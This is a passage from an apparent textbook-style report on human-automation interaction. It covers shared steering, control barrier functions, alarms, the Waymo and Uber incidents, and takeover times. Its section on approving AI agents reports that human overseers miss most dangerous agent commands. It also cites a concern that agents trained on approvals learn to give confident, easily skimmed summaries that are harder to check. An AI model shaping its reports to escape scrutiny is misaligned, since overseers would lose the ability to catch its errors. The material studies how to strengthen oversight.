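| Largest distance in a similar bend, guidance on (m) | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Largest distance in the bend after switch-off (m) | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

Continuous guidance kept the car closer to the lane centre. Drivers used more force with it but rated the drive as less work. Part of the reason may be that drivers didn't have to do much with the double-strength system. With nobody holding the wheel, it would have kept the car an average of 0.16 metres from the centre, closer than the average unaided driver did. Some drivers resisted the strong guidance, while others almost let go of the wheel.

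The after-effect was large but brief. When the double-strength guidance switched off, drivers strayed about 50% further in the bend than they did on their drive without guidance. At the worst moment they were still 3.7 seconds from crossing the lane edge, while the closest that unaided drivers came in the same bend was 5.2 seconds on average. Unaided drivers came within 2.5 seconds at their worst in the rest of the drive, but that lasted several minutes and so offered many more chances for a bad moment.

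Guidance that acted only when the error exceeded half a metre prevented large errors about as well as continuous guidance and caused no clear after-effect. However, it did little to improve average accuracy, and drivers liked it less than normal continuous guidance. A designer who mainly wants to keep a vehicle in its lane may still prefer it, because it leaves most of the steering to the driver.

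### Grip, conflict and emergencies

A machine could use the driver's grip to estimate how much control they want. *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020) describes a simulator experiment that measured grip from electrical activity in the forearm muscles. When the steering guidance weakened as drivers tightened their grip, they used less force and turned the wheel less than with the other settings.

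A loose grip is harder to interpret, because the machine may detect much the same thing whether drivers relax because they trust it or because they are looking at a phone. In *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021), distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip when they had guidance of fixed strength, which gave the machine more control. The guidance still brought their steering activity back to about the level of attentive drivers.

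Guidance can also make driving worse if the machine follows a different path from the driver. *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) reports computer simulations that used a modelled driver rather than human participants. When driver and machine aimed for the same path, the car's largest error was 0.25 metres, the same as for a tense driver steering alone and less than the 0.35 metres for a relaxed driver alone. When their paths differed, steering forces rose, and the conflict could lead to bad driving. Designers can use simulations like this to find conflicts early, but they still need tests with real drivers to learn how strongly people resist the guidance.

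In the 2022 debate, Abbink argues that force feedback keeps drivers involved and lets them feel the automation's limits. He cites a simulator experiment in which the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers with force feedback stayed on the road, while those who had handed over the steering completely took it back too late.

De Winter replies that the everyday benefits are small and that drivers may cancel them out by driving faster. In one simulator study, average speed rose from 105.7 to 113.3 km/h with steering guidance. He also doubts that a machine could predict a driver's intentions well enough to avoid conflicts during lane changes.

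De Winter's best argument against force feedback is that in emergencies it leads to more collisions than reliable automation steering alone. Akshay Bhardwaj's group tested steering around a pedestrian in a simulator, and de Winter used the results to estimate the collisions in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steers correctly in 99% of them. He expects about 10 collisions if the automation steers alone, 55 with strong force feedback and 228 with weak force feedback, because force feedback still depends partly on the driver steering the right way. When the automation failed to respond or steered into oncoming traffic, there were fewer collisions with force feedback than with automation alone. The ranking depends on how reliable the automation is in a real emergency, which a simulator can't establish.

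De Winter and colleagues end by agreeing that sharing control works better in moderately complex surroundings and taking turns works better in simple ones. Neither arrangement requires a driver to help with every action, and it can make sense to leave an emergency manoeuvre to the automation if it performs that manoeuvre reliably.

### Limiting the command near a boundary

A *control barrier function* turns safety into a single number, *h*, which is positive when the vehicle is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The machine allows any command that satisfies

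d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*

The left side is how fast *h* is changing, and γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The rule lets *h* fall quickly far from the boundary, where *h* is large, but only slowly near the boundary and not at all once there. If the person's command breaks the rule, the machine substitutes the closest command that satisfies it.

Suppose *h* is a shuttle's distance from the kerb in metres and γ is 1 per second. The operator steers so that the shuttle approaches the kerb at 0.8 metres per second. At 2 metres from the kerb, the rule allows up to 2 metres per second, so the machine does nothing. It begins to reduce the approach speed at 0.8 metres, and at 0.4 metres it allows only 0.4 metres per second. Two seconds after the machine first intervenes, the shuttle is still 0.11 metres from the kerb.

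The number *h* has to account for how the vehicle moves. For a van ahead, *h* should be the distance to the van minus the 25 metres that a shuttle needs to stop from full speed. The measurements used to calculate *h* also have to be accurate, because if a sensor places the kerb half a metre too far away, the boundary moves onto the pavement.

Limiting the operator's steering suits remote driving better than force feedback does, because the shuttle can apply the limit on board, whereas a push on the operator's wheel would arrive late over the link. But limits can conflict. If there is a kerb on one side and a cyclist moving in from the other, there may be no steering command that satisfies both, so the shuttle needs a rule for that case, such as braking.

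Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, avoid such a deadlock by limiting the machine's help instead of the person's command. Their limits always allow the machine to stop helping, so it always has a permitted choice. This is safe only if the person can control the vehicle alone, which may not be true of an operator steering over a slow video link.

### Limits that move with the fault

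Many systems adjust the machine's share of control during a task, using measurements such as the person's workload. Those measurements come from a vehicle that the machine is already helping to steer, so a faulty machine can distort the measurements that are supposed to limit its share of control.

For example, suppose a rule lets the machine help steer a shuttle as long as the shuttle stays within 0.5 metres of its average position over the past 4 seconds. A faulty camera makes the machine pull the shuttle sideways at 0.1 metres per second. The average follows 0.2 metres behind, so the rule never stops the machine. After 20 seconds, the shuttle is 2 metres off course. If the rule instead compared the shuttle's position with the path the operator would have taken alone, it would stop the machine after 5 seconds.

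Uzun and Yildiz found this weakness in their earlier method for aircraft. It kept the pilot's workload between two limits, with workload defined as the square of the pilot's command plus the square of its rate of change. When the automation's help drifted, the limits moved with the altered flight path, so the method kept allowing the faulty help.

One proposed remedy is to run, alongside the real flight, a model of the pilot flying without help. The workload limits come from this model, so a faulty machine can't change them. Another limit restricts how far the real aircraft may depart from the modelled one.

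They tested the remedy in a simulation of an F-16 fighter following changes in pitch, the angle of its nose. The pilot was also a mathematical model, so no people took part. The table compares the typical tracking error with that of the pilot alone.

| The machine's help | Change in error without the limits | Change in error with the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Working properly | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Drifting steadily | +13.8% | +0.9% |
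| Stuck at one value | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| Reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% |
| Amplified 35 times | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The limits prevented most of the harm but also removed more than half of the benefit of good help. Judged by average error alone, they would be worth using against reversed help only if the help were reversed more than about a quarter of the time. The better reason to use them is to prevent rare but severe failures, such as the unstable control loop that the amplified help caused.

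The simulation also favoured the remedy. The same equations described both the pilot in the aircraft and the pilot in the comparison model, so the model predicted perfectly what the pilot would have done alone. A real pilot, however, may be tired or change technique. The method also requires knowing what the pilot is trying to follow. The simulation supplied that signal, but a shuttle operator's chosen path has to come from the operator or from another uncertain estimate.

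### Sharing the recovery from a fault

When a vehicle fault leaves an autopilot unable to cope, the autopilot often disconnects, which can give the pilot control at the worst moment. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, tested two other ways to divide the recovery between pilot and autopilot. Both use the *capacity for manoeuvre*, which is how much of the control surfaces' range is still unused. If a surface can move 3 units and the autopilot is using 2.25, a quarter of its range remains.

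In one arrangement, an alert based on this remaining range signals the pilot to take over. Fifteen people, one of them an airline pilot and the rest mostly students, tried it in a desktop simulation with a joystick. A severe fault made the simulated aircraft respond differently and added a 0.2-second delay. The alert sounded either immediately after the fault, 1.1 seconds later (the time calculated from the remaining range) or 5.5 seconds later.

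| Who controlled the aircraft after the fault | Typical tracking error | Rise in error around the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot throughout | 478 | Not reported |
| Person, alerted immediately | 354 | 82 |
| Person, alerted after 1.1 s | 348 | 26 |
| Person, alerted after 5.5 s | 383 | 216 |

People controlled the damaged aircraft better than this simple autopilot did. The alert at 1.1 seconds gave the smoothest change of control, but its overall error was too close to the immediate alert's to tell the two apart. With a milder fault and only three participants, the timing made no clear difference to smoothness. The experiment also didn't show that pilots would notice the shrinking range themselves, since a sound signalled when to act.

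In the other arrangement, the autopilot keeps flying and the pilot adjusts one of its settings, μ. A higher μ keeps the control surfaces further from their limits but makes the aircraft follow its commands less closely. Above a threshold, the autopilot reduces its command to

(wanted command + μ × threshold) / (1 + μ)

If the limit is 3, the threshold is 2.25 and the wanted command is 4, setting μ to 1 gives a command of 3.1, which is still beyond the limit. Setting μ to 4 gives 2.6, which leaves some range for the next problem. By choosing μ, the pilot decides how much performance to give up, while the autopilot makes the rapid corrections.

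Ten people from the first experiment tried this in an F-16 simulation in which the control surfaces lost most of their effect in two steps. The aircraft followed its commands more closely and kept more range in reserve than with any of three autopilots working alone. It did even better when the autopilot also received an estimate of how severe the damage was. In principle the pilot would supply this estimate, but in the experiment the computer supplied it, with a fixed error.

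It is unclear how much of this improvement came from human judgement. Eraslan and colleagues had taught participants the best setting for each single fault and let them practise with combinations. Participants could choose values of μ from 1 to 20, while μ was fixed at 50 in the comparison autopilot that used it. A program with a table of good settings might have done as well on these faults. The researchers describe the work as a first step and didn't compare their two arrangements with each other.

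If a shuttle's steering motor weakens, the automation could stay in control. The onboard controller would keep steering, since it can correct errors much faster than an operator on a video link. The operator would decide how much to slow down, taking into account information the controller may not have, such as a passenger standing in the aisle or a school about to let out.

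## Supervising an automatic system

Supervising an automatic system is harder than it looks, because people watch poorly when little happens, and they get less practice at handling failures the longer the machine runs well. Designers can reduce both problems, mainly through alarms, staffing and the work that operators do between emergencies.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of the problem, comes from the process industries, such as chemicals and power. It begins with a designer who considers operators unreliable and tries to replace them with automation. The designer automates every task they know how to automate and leaves the rest to the operator. These tasks may be largely unrelated, and often nobody has thought about how to help a person do them.

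One task left to the operator is taking over when the automation fails. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of when and how strongly to act, so an expert who has spent years watching the automation may perform like a beginner. Operators also take over when something is wrong with the process, which requires more skill than usual.

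Knowledge of the process fades too, and people build that knowledge mainly by using it and seeing the results. In 1983, many of the people who watched automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge pointed out that later generations wouldn't have that experience.

The operator's other remaining task is to check that the automation works. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, then asks a person to check its decisions as it makes them. Nobody can follow the steps at that speed, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A shuttle operator, for example, can see that a shuttle is in its lane but can't check each steering correction. If the company automated the task because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator may not be able to judge reliably which results are acceptable.

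Bainbridge calls supervising an automatic system one of the worst types of job, boring but very responsible. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

### How long people can watch

During the Second World War, British radar operators on anti-submarine patrols were missing echoes on their screens, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how long they could keep watch. He built a blank clock face with a pointer that jumped forward one small step every second. About a dozen times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped twice as far, and the observer had to press a key. In a two-hour session, observers missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. They did better if Mackworth told them how they were doing or let them rest every other half-hour.

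Bainbridge cites Mackworth for the claim that even a highly motivated person can't watch a screen effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Mackworth's results are less extreme, since observers still caught more than 70% of the signals at the end of the session. But a supervisor who misses a quarter of faults is still a poor final safeguard.

Later researchers separated the ability to see a signal from the willingness to report it. In many tasks, much of the decline happens because people learn that signals are rare and stop reporting doubtful ones. Their ability to see signals falls mainly when events come quickly and they have to compare each one with a standard held in memory. Feedback can help with the reluctance to report, and a display that shows the normal value next to the current one can help with the loss of ability.

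People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Serious shuttle faults should be much rarer than that, so an operator can't be the main way of detecting them. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do it.

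### Most alarms are false

An accurate alarm can still be wrong most of the time. Suppose the shuttle company divides each shuttle's day into ten-minute periods, and a fault occurs in 1 period out of 1,000. The alarm detects 99% of faults and gives a false alarm in 2% of the periods without one. In 100,000 periods, there are 100 faults and 99,900 periods without a fault:

real alarms = 100 × 0.99 = 99

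false alarms = 99,900 × 0.02 = 1,998

Only 99 of the 2,097 alarms are real, or about 1 in 21. With 40 shuttles running, the operators get about five alarms an hour, and roughly four hours pass between real ones. They will soon expect the next alarm to be false, since most are.

The company can raise the threshold so that the alarm sounds only on stronger evidence, or it can require two sensors to agree. The figures for the higher threshold are illustrative.

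| Setting | Faults detected, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 99 | 1,998 | 1 in 21 |
| Higher threshold (90% detection, 0.2% false alarms) | 90 | 200 | 1 in 3 |
| Two independent sensors that must agree | 98 | 40 | 7 in 10 |

The higher threshold misses 9 more faults but avoids about 1,800 false alarms, so it is worth using if missing a fault does less harm than 200 false alarms. Operators may also deal with more faults at the higher threshold if they act on a larger share of its alarms. For example, if they act on 80% of alarms at the original threshold, they deal with 79 faults out of 100, compared with 86 if they act on 95% at the higher one.

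Two sensors may work even better, but only if their false alarms have different causes. If half of each camera's false alarms come from rain on the lenses that affects both cameras at once, the pair gives a false alarm in at least 1% of periods, and at best about 1 alarm in 11 is real.

The threshold can also depend on what the alarm does. A low threshold is reasonable if the shuttle responds by slowing down for a few seconds without telling anyone, but an alarm that interrupts an operator needs a higher one.

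Alarms also arrive together. If a power cut darkens the traffic lights and weakens the radio links, 40 shuttles could each raise two alarms, and the screen would show 80 lines for one event. Bainbridge warns that a mass of flashing red lights confuses operators, and recommends some automatic alarm analysis. The software could show "power cut, 40 shuttles affected" as one line. That line should cover only alarms that a power cut explains, because otherwise it could hide a brake fault on shuttle 14.

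Good control can hide a fault until it is serious. If a steering motor slowly weakens, the controller compensates by driving it harder, and the shuttle stays in its lane until the motor reaches its limit. An alarm on steering effort could sound days before an alarm on lane position, which would sound too late. The alarm system can also fail, and operators can't tell from silence alone whether it is still working. Bainbridge suggests "alarms on alarms" where necessary. A simple version sends a test fault through the system every hour and alerts the operators if no alarm follows.

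### Enough operators for a bad day

Suppose each of the 40 shuttles sends a request for help every half-hour, and each request takes an operator 1.5 minutes. The 80 requests an hour create 120 minutes of work, which fully occupies two operators. Because the requests arrive irregularly, the company needs a third operator. With three, the queueing formula used earlier gives an average wait of about 40 seconds.

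That calculation assumes that the shuttles need help independently of one another. If a power cut means all 40 need help at once, they create 60 minutes of work, which three operators need 20 minutes to clear. The average shuttle waits more than 9 minutes before anyone looks at it. The company would need 12 operators to clear the queue in 5 minutes.

The problem gets worse if the shuttles have to send another request at the next dark traffic light. Three operators can together answer two requests a minute, so each of the 40 shuttles gets an answer every 20 minutes on average. If the next dark light is 5 minutes away, a shuttle drives for 5 minutes and then waits for 15.

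Something similar happened to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. A spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog, and in some cases the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, told the cars to pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

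Waymo doesn't give the number of requests, the number of staff or the waiting times, so its account supports the general point of the calculation but not its figures. The company says it introduced the confirmations as a precaution when the service was small, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. A check that causes few problems in a small fleet can block streets when many cars in a large fleet need it at the same time.

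Extra staff might not have been enough. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, points out that some of the stopped taxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free certain cars first. Remote help that treats each car separately may not solve this problem. The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility that cars could lose contact with their remote helpers in a disaster.

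Waymo's remedy is to give its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This reduces the number of questions rather than the time taken to answer them. The shuttle company could let one operator's decision cover every failed traffic light in a district for an hour, like the shared approval for passing a van. The company also needs a rule for a shuttle that gets no answer, such as leaving the junction and parking at the kerb.

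### The supervising driver in Tempe

In March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a paid driver at the wheel to supervise it. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automation because she was distracted by her phone.

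The driver spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards the phone, which was streaming a television show. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

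The car's sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second in such cases, so that a false alarm could clear or the driver could take over. After that second, the software would still not brake hard if braking could only soften the crash. Uber had also disabled the car maker's emergency braking during tests, to avoid possible radar interference, so only the driver could brake hard in the last second.

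The company had made her job harder. Its test cars originally carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. In autumn 2017 it gave both tasks to one person, which let it run more cars. It had cameras pointing at the drivers but rarely checked the recordings, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. Yet through the checks it did make, it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018.

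The driver had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. The NTSB calls humans "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and notes that they are worse at detecting failures when these are rare. The driver deliberately broke the rules by streaming a show, so the crash is little evidence of how fast a conscientious driver's attention fades. It is better evidence against relying on a rule and a person's good intentions. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, monitored drivers' attention in real time and kept the car maker's emergency braking switched on.

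### Losing the skill

Evidence that automation erodes skill is harder to collect than evidence about attention, because researchers have to test people without the machine, before and after they have relied on it. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues came close to doing this for colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. The doctors used the system for some patients but not others, and the researchers compared only examinations done without it.

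Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 10 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

The study's design leaves other explanations open. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with the AI, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used it. The patients may have differed between the two periods. The centres also carried out many more examinations in the second period, counting those with the AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen without losing the ability to recognise an adenoma. The study doesn't show whether the drop lasted or whether practice would have reversed it.

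Evidence from flying suggests that some skills survive a lack of practice better than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are usually automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. This partly contradicts Bainbridge's emphasis on manual skill but supports her argument about knowledge.

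Bainbridge recommends letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or training them on a simulator if that is impractical. Since no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, the training should teach general ways of solving problems. She adds that the most successful automation may need the most training, because its operators rarely step in. Casner's results suggest that shuttle operators should practise both driving from the desk and planning detours without the routing agent.

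### Approving what an AI agent does

People who approve an AI agent's actions have much the same job, and often do it while trying to get their own work done. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before each action. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That doesn't prove they are careless, because if 1 request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

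Anthropic therefore tested whether people catch a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

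An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers blocked only 6 that the check had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands and let 110 through.

Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it published the result when it made the automatic check the default for many customers. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a deleted file would not have harmed them. Professionals working on their own code may check more carefully. But the fall from 17% to 5% happened within single sessions, so the kind of people who took part is unlikely to explain all of it.

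Many users stop approving each action as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to users changing from approving every step (a gate, in Baum and Laux's terms) to watching and stepping in when needed (a switch).

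The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data differently, saying experienced users don't intervene much more often. The reasons for interrupting are more informative than the rate. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Neither figure shows how often a user stopped something harmful. People who keep using a product for 750 sessions may also have been unlike other users from the start.

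*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and sums it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Its user gets tired of approving, starts to judge the output by signs such as fluent writing, and gradually loses the skill needed to notice errors. The paper adds a risk that Bainbridge didn't consider. If developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes the next agent harder to check.

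One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan. The drop within Anthropic's test sessions fits their account of fatigue. Their case for a lasting loss of skill is weaker because it relies partly on users' own reports and on studies of other uses of AI, such as essay writing. Their worry about feedback through training is reasonable, but they offer no measurement of it.

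### Making approval worth something

The simplest remedy is to ask people for fewer and larger decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that nobody can approve every action of an agent on a long task, and recommends predetermined decision points based on how risky and reversible the action is. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Users evidently read the plans, though they may reject many of them as a matter of taste.

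A plan doesn't guarantee what the agent will do, so someone also has to check the result. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together. This suits only actions that people can undo.

The Singapore document would also let developers relax the approvals once an agent has proved reliable. This saves effort, but people then get the least practice with the agents they trust most. An automatic check has a similar effect, because it leaves people with the rare dangerous actions it couldn't recognise.

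Planted errors can show whether people are still paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues propose inserting known errors into an agent's output, and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. The company can reduce this danger by telling operators that it plants errors and revealing each one as soon as they have decided.

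Suppose a shuttle operator approves or rejects 100 requests per shift, and 1 real request in 1,000 contains a dangerous error. If the company replaces 1 request in 50 with one containing a planted error, the operator sees about two per shift, or 40 in 20 shifts. That is enough to tell an operator who catches 90% from one who catches half. The planted errors also make dangerous requests about 20 times as common, which should make operators better at spotting them. The software must block a planted request even if the operator approves it.

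Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, but they acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may start working to the measure. An operator who knows that reviews are timed can wait before pressing "approve". Planted errors are harder to game, provided that they resemble real ones.

They also recommend regular work without the AI and rotation between tasks. For the shuttle fleet's routing agent, software could first check that a detour has no low bridges or closed roads, and the operator could then approve the street closure and its detour as one decision. Once a shift, the operator could plan a detour before seeing the agent's proposal, so that the company learns how well its operators would manage without the agent. If this takes 15 minutes, it would use about 3% of an eight-hour shift.

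## Handing control back to a person

A *handover* is the transfer of control between automation and a person. Handing control to automation is usually easier than taking it back, because the person can pick a quiet moment to switch it on. Automation tends to return control when it reaches a situation it can't handle, and by then the person may be thinking about something else.

### The procedure

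A handover to a person has six steps:

1. *Detect the limit.* The automation has to recognise early enough that it will soon need help. A shuttle that knows from its map that roadworks are 400 metres ahead can give 40 seconds' notice at full speed. One that first sees the barrier at 40 metres can give 4.
2. *Warn.* A sound or vibration reaches an operator who is looking elsewhere.
3. *Convey the situation.* The operator needs to know what has failed, what the automation is still controlling and what needs a decision. "Lane markings lost, slowing down, cyclist on the left" is far more useful than "take over".
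4. *Transfer.* Control changes at one definite moment, when the operator does something deliberate such as pressing a button. Until then the automation keeps driving.
5. *Confirm.* The display shows who now has control. The model of takeovers by Banik and Hovakimyan allows for a person's attempt to take control to fail, which is a good reason to check.
6. *Fall back.* If nobody responds before a deadline, the automation brings the vehicle to a *safe stop*, a state that it can reach without help and in which waiting does little harm.

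Sharing the steering for a few seconds can soften the fourth step, but it doesn't replace the third.

### Where the time goes

*Takeover time* is the time from the request until the person has taken control. It includes noticing the request, understanding the situation, deciding what to do and acting. For a shuttle operator, these steps might take 1, 4, 1 and 2 seconds, or 8 seconds in total. A better display could save several seconds by helping the operator understand the situation faster, while a louder alarm can shorten only the 1 second spent noticing the request.

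The parts of a takeover can also overlap or happen in the wrong order. A startled driver may grab the wheel before understanding the situation, which makes the takeover time short but the takeover dangerous.

Understanding what a complicated process is doing can take much longer than 4 seconds. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over lacks that knowledge and has to act on very little information.

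### What the driving experiments found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. In each study, a car drove itself until a request or a hazard required the driver to take over. The take-over time ended when the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button.

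The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds, a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Individual drivers vary more than these averages do, so a designer can't use the standard deviation to work out how slow the slowest drivers will be.

To find out what lengthens takeover time, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study:

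| Condition | Average change in takeover time (s) |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 |
| Doing a visual task with hands free | +0.29 |
| Being able to expect the request* | −0.54 |
| A request, compared with no request | −0.58 |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 |
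| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal only* | −1.41 |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

Drivers given more time take longer to respond because they use it to check their mirrors and settle into position, not because they are less able to respond. The longest average in the first row came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. A low average can be a bad sign, because people respond fastest when a crash is close. Some of the experiments found that drivers with little time responded quickly but braked or swerved hard.

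Age had no consistent effect on takeover time, although older people react more slowly in simple tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that takeover time largely reflects motivation rather than physical limits, and that cautious older drivers may take over quickly even when they don't have to.

The averages are probably too low for everyday driving. Most studies tested the same people under more than one condition, and people were a second faster the second time. A driver who gets a first request after months of uneventful commuting has had no such practice. The averages also left out drivers who never responded. On the other hand, people may respond more slowly in a simulator because it poses no real danger.

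A later meta-analysis of 42 papers, *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time*, sorts the tasks that occupy drivers by whether they make visual, auditory, manual or mental demands. The same four categories are useful in a control room. A shuttle operator talking to a passenger has free hands, while one steering another shuttle faces at least three of the four kinds of demand.

Timing a handover only until the driver first touches the wheel leaves out the time the driver needs to steady the steering. In a 2014 simulator experiment by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to do this after automation handed back control.

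### Recovering when the automation fails

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published an experiment on why people recover slowly when automation fails. Participants chose routes in a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from experts. The system's role ranged from none at all to making every choice. In between, it recommended a route, acted once participants agreed, or acted unless they objected. Then the system failed, and participants had to choose for themselves.

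People who had relied on the system took longer to make their first decisions without it, and low situation awareness was associated with slow decisions. They could still report the basic facts but understood less about what they meant. The loss was smaller for people who had kept more control. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working on a problem to passively watching the system solve it. Gradual loss of skill over years can't explain the result, because the experiment took place in a short laboratory session.

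A related experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload in a dynamic control task* (1999), found that people performed best in normal operation when the machine carried out the actions. But they recovered worse when the machine failed, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

### Designing for the slow tail

A time limit based on the average would be too short for a large share of handovers. Suppose the shuttle operators' takeover times have a median of 4 seconds and follow a lognormal curve, a common shape for response times, with a long tail of slow ones. If the logarithm of the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average is 4.5 seconds, and the share of late responses is as follows:

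| Time allowed (s) | Distance at 10 m/s (m) | Late responses per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 45 | 401 |
| 8 | 80 | 83 |
| 10 | 100 | 33 |
| 13 | 130 | 9 |
| 19 | 190 | 1 |

If people are given only the average time to take over, 4 in 10 handovers fail. Reducing failures to 1 in 1,000 requires allowing more than four times as long. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) likewise notes that individual times in the driving experiments could be much longer than the averages, and that the collisions come from the outliers.

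The curve also overstates how reliably operators respond, because it assumes that everyone responds eventually. If 5 requests in 1,000 get no answer because the link has dropped or the operator has left the desk, at least that many will fail however long the shuttle waits, and only a fallback helps with those.

Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer average takeover time also had a wider spread of times, with a correlation of 0.82, so a change that lowers the average will often reduce the longest times too. But they warn that their data can't show how much time is safe. The company therefore has to record its own operators' times, along with any requests that nobody answered, and base the time limit on the slowest.

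### Hands on the wheel

Many cars check that a driver is ready by measuring force on the steering wheel. A driver with a hand on the wheel doesn't need time to reach for it, but may not have noticed a stopped lorry, or may expect the car to brake for it.

In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues published experiments in which 76 people supervised a very reliable car on a test track for about half an hour. The car then failed to avoid an obstacle, either a large bag or a stationary car. Reminders had kept the drivers' hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, and the researchers had told them about the car's limits. Even so, 21 of the 76 hit the obstacle while looking at it. Some drivers apparently expected the car to avoid it.

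Eye tracking has the same weakness, since those drivers were looking in the right direction. A better check requires an action that only a person who understands the scene can do. For instance, the operator could have to mark the obstacle on the video before the shuttle's desk controls become active. That might take another second or two, so it suits a shuttle that has already stopped.

### Air France 447

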